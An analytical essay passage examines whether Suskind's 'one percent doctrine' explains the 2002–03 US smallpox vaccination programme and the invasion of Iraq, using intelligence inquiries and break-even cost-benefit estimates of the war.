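The evidence for Cheney's view is second-hand. In October 2002 the Associated Press named him among the top officials who supported vaccinating most Americans before any attack, according to KFF Health News' *In Shift of Stance, HHS, CDC, NIH Officials Say They Support Smallpox*. The Institute of Medicine's official review, *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005), also cites press reports that he preferred widespread vaccination in advance. The Nation's *A Pox on America* describes his original position more mildly, as offering the vaccine to anyone who wanted it. Donald Henderson, a physician who had led the campaign to eradicate smallpox, advised the White House against mass vaccination. A 2009 post on the blog Enik Rising paraphrases a radio interview in which Henderson said he was called to a press conference to announce mass vaccination, at Cheney's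 insistence, and found on arrival that it had been cancelled. HuffPost's *Germ Warfare*, an openly hostile article, says that Cheney's chief of staff, Lewis "Scooter" Libby, pressed for vaccinating the entire population.

Cheney probably wanted to go further than the health officials did, but these accounts do not show that he was applying the one percent doctrine. His reported reason was doubt that the health department could vaccinate people fast enough to stop an outbreak, which is a sound argument under the ordinary test. If the response after an attack would be slow, vaccinating beforehand saves more lives, which lowers the break-even probability. None of the reports mentions how likely he thought an attack was.

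In June 2002 the government's vaccine advisers, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, opposed vaccinating the public, and their chairman, John Modlin, suggested vaccinating up to 20,000 people on special response teams. By July newspapers were reporting a government plan to vaccinate half a million people. In October the committee accepted that figure, reasoning that patients would go to the nearest emergency department and that some 5,100 hospitals would each need about 100 vaccinated staff. Modlin called this a "back-of-the-envelope" calculation. Paul Offit, the only member who dissented, felt that "the course was already set".

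Bush had worried publicly about fatal complications, and the plan he announced on December 13 was a compromise. He said, "Our government has no information that a smallpox attack is imminent," but thought it prudent to prepare (White House, 2002). Vaccination would be compulsory for selected troops and voluntary for civilians. Officials spoke of vaccinating about 500,000 health workers within 30 days, then up to 10 million more health workers, police and firefighters. From 2004, members of the public who insisted could have a newer vaccine, though the government did not recommend it. The country also had enough vaccine in store for everyone. Because vaccine causes no deaths while it is in storage, a stockpile is worth having at a much lower probability of attack than a vaccination campaign is.

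The administration thus took different steps for different groups against a single threat, largely in line with the break-even test, and rejected the most drastic proposal. It did not base these decisions on the published model, which appeared on January 30, 2003, six days after civilian vaccination began. A commentary from Harvard's Belfer Center criticized the government as too timid, contrasting its caution in defending Americans at home with its readiness to attack enemies abroad. The contrast is real, but vaccinating the public would have killed some Americans, and estimates of the number were publicly available.

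### Fewer than 40,000 volunteers

By October 10, 2003, only 38,542 civilians had accepted the vaccine, according to figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which ran the programme, cited in Watanabe's *Smallpox Vaccination Plan Is 'Kaput'*. That was under 8 percent of the first target, and the total was still below 40,000 at the end of 2004. The armed forces, which could order vaccination, vaccinated 455,000 people, according to Relias Media's *IOM*.

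Compensation was an early obstacle. The law protected vaccine makers and clinics from lawsuits, but a nurse who fell ill after volunteering had no assurance of payment, and some states held back until Congress settled the matter. Bush signed a compensation law on April 30, 2003, three months after the programme began. By then only a few hundred people a week were volunteering.

Heart problems had caused much of the damage. In late March two civilian women and a man in the military programme died of heart attacks within about three weeks of vaccination. All three had heart disease or risk factors for it, and researchers later found no more heart attacks than expected among that many people. But the CDC recorded 21 suspected or probable civilian cases of heart inflammation in 2003, about one for every 1,800 people vaccinated, and the Defense Department judged that the vaccine was the likely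 cause of the cases among troops. Doctors had not listed heart inflammation among the expected complications. Careful screening seems to have worked against the known risks, since three of the four serious complications seen in the past did not occur.

If the unforeseen complication had doubled the expected vaccine deaths among health workers to 50, the break-even probability for a high-impact airport attack would have risen from 0.2 to 0.4 percent. Including the program's cost raises it more. The CDC had estimated 10 to 15 dollars a person, but surveys of state and local agencies found averages of 265 and 204 dollars. One estimate for the second phase was 600 million to one billion dollars. At Stern and Wiener's 6.5 million dollars a life, that equals roughly 90 to 150 deaths, and adding these to the 25 expected vaccine deaths raises the threshold to between 0.9 and 1.4 percent. The comparison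 is rough because the second phase also included police and firefighters, but it suggests that the decision to vaccinate every health worker was closer than a count of vaccine deaths implies. Including cost weakens the case for mass vaccination more. At even 50 dollars a person, vaccinating 200 million people would cost the equivalent of about 1,500 deaths and raise the minimum threshold for adding the public from 1.1 to 4.7 percent.

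The smallpox programme also disrupted other health services. Of the local health agencies surveyed in March 2003, 79 percent said the smallpox work had harmed their other preparations for bioterrorism. Some delayed childhood immunisations or cancelled family planning clinics, and one county struggled to contain a tuberculosis outbreak while the programme and budget cuts left it short of staff.

The CDC had asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to follow the programme. The institute's committee did not judge whether the policy was right, but it concluded in *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program* that the government had never properly explained why vaccination was urgent or why it wanted those numbers. It presumed that the top of the executive branch had limited what the CDC could say. When volunteers fell short, the CDC suggested that as few as 50,000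 might be enough, without giving evidence for that figure either. The committee could not tell whether the country was any better prepared, because nobody had assessed it.

In two surveys in late 2002, 61 and 73 percent of health workers said they were willing to be vaccinated. When they were asked to take the vaccine's known risk, many wanted to know how likely an attack was. The president of one large hospital system told the committee that he lacked the evidence to vaccinate even a core group of 100, and wondered whether officials were withholding something worse.

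### The missing probability

Officials probably had no good estimate to share. Modlin said they had told his committee that the risk was low but not zero, and added, "We obviously can't put a number on that." Bozzette and colleagues could calculate how likely an attack had to be to justify each policy, but people could only guess whether the actual probability was higher or lower.

Anyone using the model also had to guess the chance of each kind of attack separately. Someone who put the chance of a building attack at 5 percent and of a high-impact airport attack at 0.1 percent would expect vaccinating health workers to save about 18 lives, too few to justify 25 deaths from the vaccine. Raising the chance of the airport attack to 0.2 percent increases the expected number of lives saved to about 31. Intelligence estimates are not that precise, so the model could not determine whether to vaccinate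 health workers. It was more useful for deciding whether to vaccinate the public, because only a confident belief that a very large attack was coming would have justified the deaths.

The prospect of war with Iraq pushed the guesses up. Julie Gerberding, the CDC's director, said in October 2002 that the government now wanted to vaccinate far more than 20,000 people because, although there was still no imminent threat, the country was considering war and "the context has changed a bit". Jerome Hauer, a health official who advised Bush and Cheney on vaccination, told the Los Angeles Times (2002) that Saddam Hussein might become desperate, and compared him to a cornered dog. On this reasoning, a war meant to remove the danger of Iraqi weapons would also make their use more likely, which is a countervailing risk. That risk depended on Iraq having the virus, and in 2004 the Senate Intelligence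 Committee judged the evidence for that to be weak.

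## How far the rule explains the invasion of Iraq, 2002–2003

American and British troops invaded Iraq in March 2003. Suskind argues that the one percent doctrine guided the policies behind the invasion, according to WBUR (2006), a Boston radio station that interviewed him. As Judis describes Suskind's account, Cheney applied his reasoning about the Pakistani scientists to the possibility that Saddam Hussein would develop a nuclear weapon and give it to terrorists, who would explode it in the United States. Cheney reasoned that even if the chance was only one percent, the United States had to make sure it never happened.

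Applying the rule to Iraq stretched it a long way. Mahmood had met bin Laden, and the police could question him. For an Iraqi bomb to reach an American city, Hussein would have had to build one and give it to a group he did not control, and the group would have had to smuggle it in. The proposed response was to overthrow a government. Commonweal's reviewer saw no sign that Suskind had interviewed Bush or Cheney, so Suskind's claim that the doctrine drove the decision needs checking against what officials wrote and did at the time. If he is right, the record should show that they were willing to fight over a chance they knew to be small, lost interest in the evidence, and treated other dangerous states much as they treated Iraq.

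### How likely officials thought the danger was

On August 26, 2002, Cheney told a convention of veterans in Nashville that there was "no doubt" Hussein had weapons of mass destruction and "no doubt" he was amassing them to use against the United States and its allies. In the White House transcript, *Vice President Speaks at VFW 103rd National Convention* (2002), he expressed uncertainty mainly about when Hussein would get a nuclear weapon, which he expected "fairly soon". He named Hussein's son-in-law, who had defected in 1995, among his sources for the claim that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The son-in-law was dead by early 1996, and most intelligence agencies dated the revival to the end of 1998, so he could not have provided evidence of it. Rice later wrote that after the speech Bush asked her to call Cheney and tell him that the president had not yet made a decision.

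When Cheney spoke, the intelligence agencies had never written a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), their most authoritative joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of a later Senate report, members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for one in September, during the debate about war. The agencies finished it on October 1. In its *Key Judgments* (2002), they concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. They also admitted that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of these weapons programmes.

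The agencies rated their confidence in their main judgments, meaning how good the evidence was rather than how likely the event was. They had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons and was continuing its weapons programmes. They had moderate confidence that it did not yet have a nuclear weapon but was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009. They had low confidence in their ability to judge whether Hussein would attack the United States secretly, or whether in desperation he would share chemical or biological weapons with al-Qaeda. They thought there was an even chance that Iraq's weapons programme included smallpox, the subject of the vaccination debate.

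Some agencies dissented. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought Iraq was making at least a limited effort to keep its nuclear options open, but saw no compelling case for a full weapons programme and refused to predict when Iraq might have a bomb. It called the claims that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". Most agencies took Iraq's purchases of high-strength aluminium tubes as strong evidence that it was building centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Energy Department's experts thought the tubes were poorly suited to that use, and the State Department's bureau thought they were far more likely to be for artillery rockets. Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq had designed its small drones mainly to spread chemical or biological agents.

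Even with these dissents, the estimate put the probability of Iraqi weapons far above one percent. Officials outside the agencies sounded even more certain. In December 2002, according to Woodward, Bush was unimpressed by a CIA rehearsal of the public case, and Tenet assured him that the case was a "slam dunk". Tenet later said he had meant only that the agency could strengthen the public presentation. Either way, they were discussing how to persuade the public of something they already believed. On February 5, 2003, Powell told the Security Council that solid sources supported every statement he made and that he was presenting facts, not assertions.

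In July 2003, when troops had been in Iraq for four months and had found no weapons stockpiles, Cheney defended the war by pointing to the strength of the agencies' warning. He told an audience at the American Enterprise Institute that to "shrug off such a warning would have been irresponsible in the extreme", according to The Washington Times (2003). He had good reason to cite his own rule instead, since it would have let him argue that even a small chance had justified the war.

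In *One Percent Madness*, the journalist Robert Parry (2006) argues that even if the doctrine freed officials from needing hard evidence, they still had to win public support. He says they spoke in such absolute terms because the public would not have backed a war over a remote possibility. This is plausible, so speeches alone cannot settle what officials privately believed. But in the NIE, which was classified, intelligence agencies also expressed high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

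The doctrine fits one part of the argument for war much better. The administration's worst fear was that Hussein would obtain a nuclear weapon and give it to terrorists. If, for illustration, he had an 80 percent chance of building one within the decade and then a 2 percent chance of giving it away, the chance of both would be 1.6 percent. Parry reports that some analysts put the whole scenario below one percent. The agencies judged that Iraq was avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States for the time being because exposure would give Washington a stronger reason for war. They thought Hussein might turn to al-Qaeda for a last chance at revenge if he became desperate enough, and an invasion was the thing most likely to make him desperate.

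Officials said little in public about how improbable this second step was. In Nashville, Cheney spoke of dictators who were "prepared to share" their weapons with terrorists, as though that were established. In a speech that October, which Stern and Wiener quote, Bush said, "Facing clear evidence of peril, we cannot wait for the final proof," and warned that the proof might be a mushroom cloud. He was claiming strong evidence while lowering the amount required. His evidence concerned the weapons, but he needed the lower standard to argue that Iraq might share them with terrorists. The government accepted that possibility, the one link between Iraq and the fears of September 11, although its own analysts could not properly assess it.

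### How the doubts disappeared

The Senate Intelligence Committee spent a year interviewing more than 200 people and reading tens of thousands of pages for its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). According to the summary in Kerr's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004), the committee found that the main judgments of the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) either overstated the underlying reports or were not supported by them. In *Senators Find Fault With Pre-war Iraq Intelligence* (2004), the committee's vice chairman, Jay Rockefeller, said that analysts presumed Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, never questioned this, and read almost every ambiguous report as confirming it. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned* adds that the CIA discarded information that did not fit.

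A process like this can produce near certainty from almost no evidence, without anyone lying or applying a one percent rule. Imagine analysts who are 70 percent sure that Iraq has the weapons and who receive five ambiguous reports, each of which would be just as likely to turn up if Iraq had none. The reports are worthless as evidence, so the analysts should still be 70 percent sure. If they instead treat each report as twice as likely to turn up if Iraq has the weapons, they become nearly 99 percent sure.

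An Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. American agencies based much of their case for these laboratories on his account, and Powell presented it to the Security Council as eyewitness testimony. In 2011 the defector admitted that he had invented it.

Bush appointed a commission of his own, led by Laurence Silberman, a federal judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator. The WMD Commission (2005) told him that the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about Iraq's weapons, and that it had failed to make clear how much of its analysis rested on assumptions. The commission found that the agencies had told Bush what they believed, and it saw no sign that they had distorted the evidence. But it concluded that the president's daily intelligence briefings had overstated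 the case by using attention-grabbing headlines and repeating doubtful data. The Senate committee had asked to see these briefings, and the White House had refused.

The agencies removed some of their doubts when they wrote for the public. On October 4, 2002, three days after the classified estimate, Tenet published an unclassified paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). The classified text begins "We judge that Iraq has continued" its programmes, and the public text begins "Iraq has continued" them. The agencies had privately judged that they were seeing only a portion of Iraq's efforts, which was partly an admission of ignorance. The public paper turned this into an accusation, that "Baghdad hides large portions" of them. The Senate committee's chapter, *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, describes the two sets of judgments as almost identical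 in substance. That is fair, since the agencies did believe the claims, but the public version gave readers less sense of how much was inference. Congress voted to authorise force a week after the paper was published.

In September 2002 the British government published a dossier stating that Iraq could deploy some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order. An inquiry led by Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, reported in 2004 that the dossier had not made the limits of the intelligence clear enough, and that it should not have included the 45-minute claim without explaining which weapons it meant. Butler found no deliberate distortion. A later inquiry led by John Chilcot, a retired official, concluded in 2016 that the government had presented the threat with a certainty that the intelligence did not justify, and that ministers should have challenged the intelligence but did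 not.

Past mistakes help to explain why so many people leaned the same way. Cheney told the veterans that before the 1991 Gulf War analysts had assured him that Hussein was at least five years from a nuclear weapon, and that investigators later learned he had been perhaps one year away. Butler thought British analysts were overreacting to similar underestimates, and that worst-case estimates risked losing their caveats and becoming the accepted view. Stern and Wiener argue that the Bush administration was reluctant to repeat the mistake of September 11, when the next attack might involve WMD. Officials who have twice been surprised by a danger they underrated will naturally give more weight to the next warning. This is reasonable when missing a threat would do so much harm, provided the extra weight affects what they decide and not how likely they judge the threat to be.

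Under the doctrine as Suskind describes it, officials respond to a small chance of attack as if it were a certainty, but they don't raise their estimate of that chance. In the case of Iraq, the estimate itself reflected the worst case. An administration that openly followed the rule would not have needed an exaggerated estimate for its own decisions, because an honest low one would have been enough.

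The months before the war provide better support for Suskind. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no stockpiles in hundreds of inspections. On March 7, 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the IAEA, told the Security Council his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. On March 16 Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong. He had already argued in August that a return of inspectors would give no assurance of Iraq's compliance and might bring "false comfort". If no result could have reassured him, the inspections had no bearing on the decision, as the doctrine would predict. But he would not have needed to dispute ElBaradei's findings if he thought evidence was irrelevant. His response also fits someone who was certain that Iraq was a threat, or who wanted the war for other reasons.

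After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than a thousand American, British and Australian specialists, searched the country. The group concluded in its final report, in the autumn of 2004, that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, ended its nuclear programme the same year and abandoned its biological programme in the mid-1990s. It found only small numbers of old chemical munitions. It also concluded that Hussein wanted to rebuild his weapons once the UN lifted its sanctions, and that he had left others unsure whether he still had any, partly to deter Iran.

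By the doctrine's own standard, the absence of weapons does not show that the war was a mistake. Hussein still wanted weapons and had scientists who had worked on them. An official who knew in 2002 that Iraq had no weapons could still have argued that there was a one percent chance of an Iraqi weapon reaching terrorists some day. On Suskind's reading of the doctrine, that chance would have been enough to justify the invasion.

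None of the early inquiries settled how Bush and Cheney used the intelligence they were given. The Silberman–Robb commission had no authority to investigate this, according to SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*. The Senate committee put off the question of officials' public statements and published its last reports in 2008. Rockefeller, a Democrat and by then the chairman, accused the administration of repeatedly presenting claims as fact when the intelligence contradicted them, did not support them or did not exist. The Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel* reproduces his statement. Together, the inquiries suggest that analysts made honest mistakes and that politicians then claimed more than the analysts had told them.

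### North Korea, Iran and Pakistan

The United States had better grounds to worry about North Korea and Iran than about Iraq. In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea over a secret effort to enrich uranium. By January 2003 North Korea had expelled the IAEA's inspectors and announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the CIA already thought it might have one or two nuclear bombs. In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz, and in February 2003 IAEA officials saw centrifuges there. The State Department considered Iran the most active state sponsor of terrorism.

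If the concern was that a country's bomb might reach terrorists, Pakistan was the obvious country to examine. It had tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and Mahmood, whose conversations with bin Laden prompted Cheney's remark, had worked in its nuclear program. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led its uranium enrichment, sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and in 2004 confessed to spreading nuclear technology.

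The United States did not invade North Korea, Iran or Pakistan. It opened talks with North Korea through that country's neighbours, supported European negotiations with Iran, and gave Pakistan large amounts of aid as an ally against al-Qaeda. Parry concludes that officials could choose when to apply the doctrine. They could invoke it to defeat colleagues who came to meetings "with binders of intelligence analyses", and return to caution when they preferred to leave a threat alone. Washington Monthly's reviewer similarly reads Suskind as describing a rule that gives officials a reason to ignore analysis they do not want.

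A defender of Suskind could reply that a government following the doctrine might still decide against war with North Korea or Pakistan, because treating a threat as certain still leaves the harm of the response to be considered. War with North Korea could have been catastrophic, because its artillery could reach Seoul. An attack on Pakistan might have broken up the state and scattered the weapons the attack was meant to secure. Iraq had a much weaker army after a lost war and twelve years of sanctions, and Cheney expected the invasion to go well. In Nashville he cited a prediction that the people of Basra and Baghdad would greet the Americans with joy.

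But this defence implies that the probability of the threat was not why officials chose Iraq. Pakistan, North Korea, Iran and Iraq could all have met a one percent threshold. Iraq stood out because officials expected the war to cost little and badly wanted Hussein gone, and the doctrine does not explain either.

### Other explanations of the war

The official explanation is that Bush and his advisers made a sincere error, acting on intelligence they believed and on fear of another attack. The historian Melvyn Leffler comes close to this view in *Confronting Saddam Hussein*, which gives great weight to officials' fear after September 11. Costigliola (2023), in *RJISSF Roundtable 15-6*, admires the research but notes that it rests largely on interviews with the people who planned the war, and that the scholars reviewing it were not fully convinced. Common Dreams' *Why Did Bush Go to War in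 Iraq?* (2019) finds no evidence for sincere error beyond the officials' own words. That goes too far, since the classified estimate records the same beliefs about chemical and biological weapons. But the article is right that the estimate cannot explain a policy that was well advanced before anyone requested the estimate.

Suskind's own sources offered a different motive. Kakutani (2006), in *Personality, Ideology and Bush's Terror Wars*, quotes his report that, according to people who attended National Security Council briefings in 2002, the main purpose of the war was "to make an example" of Hussein and so warn anyone else who thought of acquiring destructive weapons or defying the United States. Documents cited by Common Dreams support this. On September 30, 2001, Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, advised Bush to aim for new regimes in Afghanistan and in one or two other states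 that supported terrorism. The next month Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official, wrote that action against Iraq would make it easier to confront other governments.

For the purpose of making an example of Iraq, the probability that it had weapons hardly mattered, and a weak enemy was an advantage. This motive explains the choice of Iraq over North Korea better than the doctrine does. It also fits poorly with the title of Suskind's book, which suggests that a small chance of catastrophe drove policy. Peter Dale Scott, reviewing the book for Consortium News, cites a page on which Suskind names WMD as the "primary impetus" for the invasion. The two claims are compatible if the example was meant to frighten other governments out of acquiring WMD. In the break-even test, deterring several states at once would be an extra benefit of the war and would lower the probability at which invading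 Iraq seemed worthwhile. That benefit would have to be weighed against the chance that the invasion led those governments to arm faster.

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 2003 that democracy was central to Bush's thinking. He thought the administration believed that a country's form of government largely determines how it behaves abroad, and that the United States had a rare chance to remake world politics. *What Was It All About After All?* lists a democratic Iraq, as a model for other Arab countries and Iran, among the administration's main justifications, along with removing WMD and demonstrating American resolve. Cheney gave a version of all three in his Nashville speech, where he told veterans that overthrowing Hussein would encourage moderates throughout the region and help the Israeli-Palestinian peace process. Democracy became much more prominent in official speeches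 after the search for weapons failed, so it is hard to know how much it had mattered before.

Some of the war's supporters had wanted Hussein gone for years. In *Ideas Floating Free*, FitzGerald describes a group that Cheney, then secretary of defense, set up in 1990 to define America's military role after the Cold War. It included Paul Wolfowitz and Lewis Libby, who both held senior posts again in 2001. FitzGerald reports that many in the administration thought overthrowing Hussein would deter other hostile states and shift the balance of power in the Middle East. Scott thinks Suskind left out the most important long-held aim, control of Iraqi oil, and points out that Cheney's energy task force studied maps of Iraq's oil reserves in early 2001. Common Dreams rejects oil as a main cause. These aims explain why Iraq was a possible target, but they had not led to an invasion before September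 2001, so something else must explain the timing.

Several of these motives probably operated together, and different officials may have had different ones. Wolfowitz, Rumsfeld's deputy, told *Vanity Fair* in May 2003 that officials had settled on WMD as the core reason because it was the one everyone could agree on.

### Cause, habit of mind or label

The sequence of events is evidence against the doctrine being the origin of the war. Rumsfeld wrote his memo on new regimes at least a month before Cheney's remark. In November 2001, the month of the remark, he ordered his commander to plan the removal of Iraq's government, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. His notes for a meeting on November 27 begin "Focus on WMD". The Archive takes this as a sign that officials were already looking for a justification, although the words could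 also refer to military targets. By July 2002, more than two months before the NIE, the head of British foreign intelligence, Richard Dearlove, was reporting from Washington that Bush meant to remove Hussein by force and to justify it by the combination of terrorism and WMD.

The doctrine is a more plausible explanation as a habit of mind. Washington planned the war for most of a year before anyone requested a full assessment of the threat, and the request came from senators. The New York Review of Books credits a history by Robert Draper, who says he interviewed more than three hundred people, with showing that there was "no 'process' of any kind" at any stage, from the decision to invade to the plans for governing Iraq. People who had stopped asking how probable a danger was might well behave this way, but so might people working for a president who already distrusted policy analysis. The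 Washington Monthly's reviewer describes Bush as such a president and calls the doctrine "tailor made" for him. On that view, it excused a habit he already had.

Suskind published his label three years after the invasion, when it was widely known that the weapons had not been found. Applied to Iraq as a whole, it suggests that the government knowingly went to war over a slim chance. That fairly describes the fear that Iraq would arm al-Qaeda, but it is misleading about whether Iraq had the weapons, because officials and analysts had convinced themselves that the chance was high. The distinction affects whether better intelligence could have prevented the war. It would not have changed the mind of an official who was content to act on a one percent chance, but it might have changed the votes of legislators who believed the weapons were nearly certain to exist. Pat Roberts, the Republican chairman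 of the Senate committee and an ally of the administration, acknowledged in 2004 that Congress might not have authorised force if it had received correct information.

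## What the war cost and the dangers it created

Officials who overestimated the danger from Iraq also underestimated the cost and length of the war. The administration was reluctant to give a figure but appeared to expect the war to cost less than $100 billion. Lawrence Lindsey, Bush's economic adviser, evidently lost his job for saying publicly that it would cost between $100 billion and $200 billion. In February 2003 Rumsfeld predicted that the war would last between six days and six months. In June 2005 he said the insurgency might go on for up to twelve years.

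Stern, a terrorism specialist, and Wiener, a law professor who works on risk regulation, compare forecasts like these with the results. They assess the invasion much as a regulator would assess a ban on a chemical. They make the break-even comparison, weighing a lower risk of attack with Iraqi weapons, and side benefits such as an end to Hussein's killing of Iraqis, against the financial cost and every countervailing risk. Consequences that nobody can quantify can be described in words, because the aim is to make sure that officials consider every important one. Stern and Wiener want officials to make the comparison before they decide, and to repeat it afterwards to correct their forecasts.

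Terrorists react to countermeasures, unlike most of the risks that regulators deal with. When airports installed metal detectors, terrorists found other ways to attack planes, and when governments put concrete barriers around embassies, terrorists built bigger bombs. A forecast of what a war will achieve will therefore usually be too optimistic if it ignores how the enemy will respond.

After the invasion, public debate was mostly about whether Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction. Stern and Wiener argue that the answer could not settle whether the war was right, because a real threat is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify a response. They accept that even a low probability of weapons might have justified attacking if the war was forecast to have low costs and few side effects. But they doubt that anyone in government carefully weighed the threat against the costs of war, and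 they think a careful comparison could well have come out against invading, because heavy costs were likely from the start. They concede that they relied on public information and had some benefit of hindsight.

### Three estimates of costs and benefits

In 2002, before the war, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that a short, favourable war would cost $99 billion over a decade and a long, unfavourable one $1,924 billion. The low figure consists of $156 billion of spending on combat, occupation, reconstruction and aid, less $57 billion that the United States would gain from cheaper oil and a stronger economy. In the high case, more expensive oil and a weaker economy account for $1,169 billion, more than all the spending. Nordhaus did not count deaths or try to estimate benefits, and he warned that cost forecasts made before a war are usually too low.

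Davis, Murphy and Topel, also economists, compared invasion with thirty years or so of containing Hussein. Their paper is dated March 20, 2003, the day the invasion began. They expected the war to cost the United States and its allies $125 billion and to kill about 35,000 people, most of them Iraqis. Against that they set $380 billion saved on containment, $200 billion saved on domestic security and $50 billion for the avoided damage of another attack like September 11. They also expected the war to save at least 200,000 Iraqi lives. They put no price on deaths, so Stern and Wiener added one, at $6.5 million for an American and $3.5 million for an Iraqi. (The Iraqi figure is lower because the method ties the value of a life to income, a practice many people would reject.)

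In 2005, more than two years into the war, Wallsten and Kosec estimated that it had so far cost $428 billion, including deaths and injuries on all sides, and had avoided $116 billion in costs.

| | Nordhaus, 2002 | Davis and colleagues, 2003 | Wallsten and Kosec, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | the decade after the war | about 30 years from 2003 | 2003 to 2005 |
| Costs | $99 billion to $1,924 billion | $262.5 billion | $428 billion |
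| Benefits | not estimated | $1,330 billion or more | $116 billion |
| Main omissions | deaths, all benefits other than economic gains | oil prices, the wider economy, Iraqi weapons, new dangers | oil prices, the wider economy, any effect on terrorism |

Davis and colleagues clearly underestimated the cost of the war, although the totals are not directly comparable. By 2005 the United States, its allies and Iraq had spent $268 billion, more than twice what Davis and colleagues had forecast for a 30-year period. About 32,000 people had died, nearly as many as they had expected over the whole 30 years.

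Their estimate of the benefits is also weak. More than half of it is the value of Iraqi lives saved, which they calculated by projecting forward the death toll of the previous two decades. That toll included the Iran–Iraq war, the campaign against the Kurds and deaths from UN sanctions. By 2003 the war with Iran was over, and the Security Council could have ended the sanctions without an invasion. Wallsten and Kosec borrowed the low end of this projection, 10,000 lives a year, which accounts for $85 billion of their $116 billion in benefits. Excluding those lives, they estimated that the war had cost $428 billion and saved $32 billion. When they include the lives and project to 2015, the costs rise to $576 billion and the savings to $313 billion.

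The number of Iraqi deaths is uncertain too. Iraq Body Count, a group of independent researchers, had recorded roughly 24,000 civilian deaths by June 2005. Public health researchers surveyed households and estimated that the war had caused about 100,000 civilian deaths by October 2004. Iraq Body Count misses deaths that nobody reports, and the survey's estimate has a wide margin of error because it projects from a small sample. Replacing the 30,000 deaths in Wallsten and Kosec's calculation with 100,000 would raise their estimate of the war's cost from $428 billion to about $670 billion.

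Later estimates are much larger. *Blood and Treasure* (Crawford, 2023), a paper for Brown University's Costs of War project, estimates more than half a million deaths from the wars in Iraq and Syria and a cost of $2.89 trillion. That cost covers American spending up to 2050, including veterans' care and the later campaign against Islamic State (Army Times, *Wars in Iraq and Syria cost half a million lives, nearly $3T*, 2023). Not all of it can be attributed to the decision to invade Iraq, because Syria's civil war began in 2011 and had its own causes. But it is well above Nordhaus's high case from 2002, which many people would have thought alarmist at the time.

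The break-even formula can be applied to these sums by assuming an attack that would kill 500,000 people and, generously, an invasion that was sure to prevent it. The net cost that Wallsten and Kosec found, $312 billion, equals about 48,000 deaths at $6.5 million each. The war would then have been worthwhile only if the chance of the attack was at least 9.6 percent. If the chance was one percent, the war did almost ten times as much harm as good. For Crawford's $2.89 trillion, a fairer value is $10 million a life, which allows for inflation. Her sum then equals 289,000 deaths, and the threshold rises to 58 percent without counting any deaths in the war. Adding half a million deaths makes the cost greater than the harm from the attack, so on those figures the invasion fails even if the attack was certain. The result is rough, because a nuclear explosion in a large city might kill more than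 500,000 people and the calculation gives Hussein's removal no value. Still, treating the threat as certain would not have been enough to justify a war this costly, so officials also had to believe that it would cost little.

### Recruits, attacks and Islamic State

Stern and Wiener list increased terrorism among the countervailing risks. Before the invasion many specialists had already predicted that an American occupation of a Muslim country would help al-Qaeda to recruit, since its leaders told followers that the United States was at war with Islam. In October 2003 Rumsfeld asked whether the United States was capturing, killing or deterring more terrorists each day than radical clerics were recruiting and training. Israel's government, which takes a hard line on terrorism, stopped demolishing the homes of militants' relatives after its analysts found that the demolitions produced more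 attacks.

In April 2006 the American intelligence agencies assessed global terrorism in a National Intelligence Estimate. Newspapers reported parts of it that September, and Bush ordered the release of its key judgments. *Global Terrorism* (Kaptur, 2006), a speech by a Democratic congresswoman, placed them in the Congressional Record. The agencies judged that the war in Iraq had become a "cause celebre" for jihadists, militants who believe they are fighting a worldwide war in defence of Islam, and that it was shaping a new generation of terrorist leaders. They thought jihadists were growing in number and spreading to more countries, although they could not measure the growth precisely. They listed Iraq as one of four causes of the spread, along with old grievances, slow reform in Muslim countries and hostility to the United States.

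The same document contained some support for Bush's policy. The agencies said that American-led efforts had seriously damaged al-Qaeda's leadership, and that fewer fighters would carry on if those leaving Iraq believed they had failed. The White House's *The Rest of the Story* (2006), issued the same day as the press coverage it answered, argued that the estimate matched what Bush had been saying, and quoted him on the extremists who had come to Iraq to stop a free society from emerging. Both sides could accept that Iraq had become the central battlefield. The judgment that perceived defeat would discourage jihadists was a reason to win the war once it had begun, but not to start it, because there had been no Iraqi jihad to defeat before the invasion.

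The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, later released a fuller text (ODNI, 2015) that is more careful than either side's version. The agencies expected Iraq to produce significantly fewer terrorist leaders than the war against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan had, because fewer foreigners had gone to fight and most Iraqi insurgents had motives other than jihad. They were more worried that prolonged instability could create "jihad safe zones", like Fallujah in 2004, from which groups could plan attacks abroad. They also noted that jihadists had needed little or no earlier foothold in Iraq to exploit the collapse of security there.

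The American government counted about 14,000 terrorist attacks worldwide in 2006, about 3,000 more than in 2005. Nearly half were in Iraq, and most of the victims were Iraqis. The count is a poor measure of the danger to Americans at home because it combines attacks by global jihadists with the killing of civilians in a civil war.

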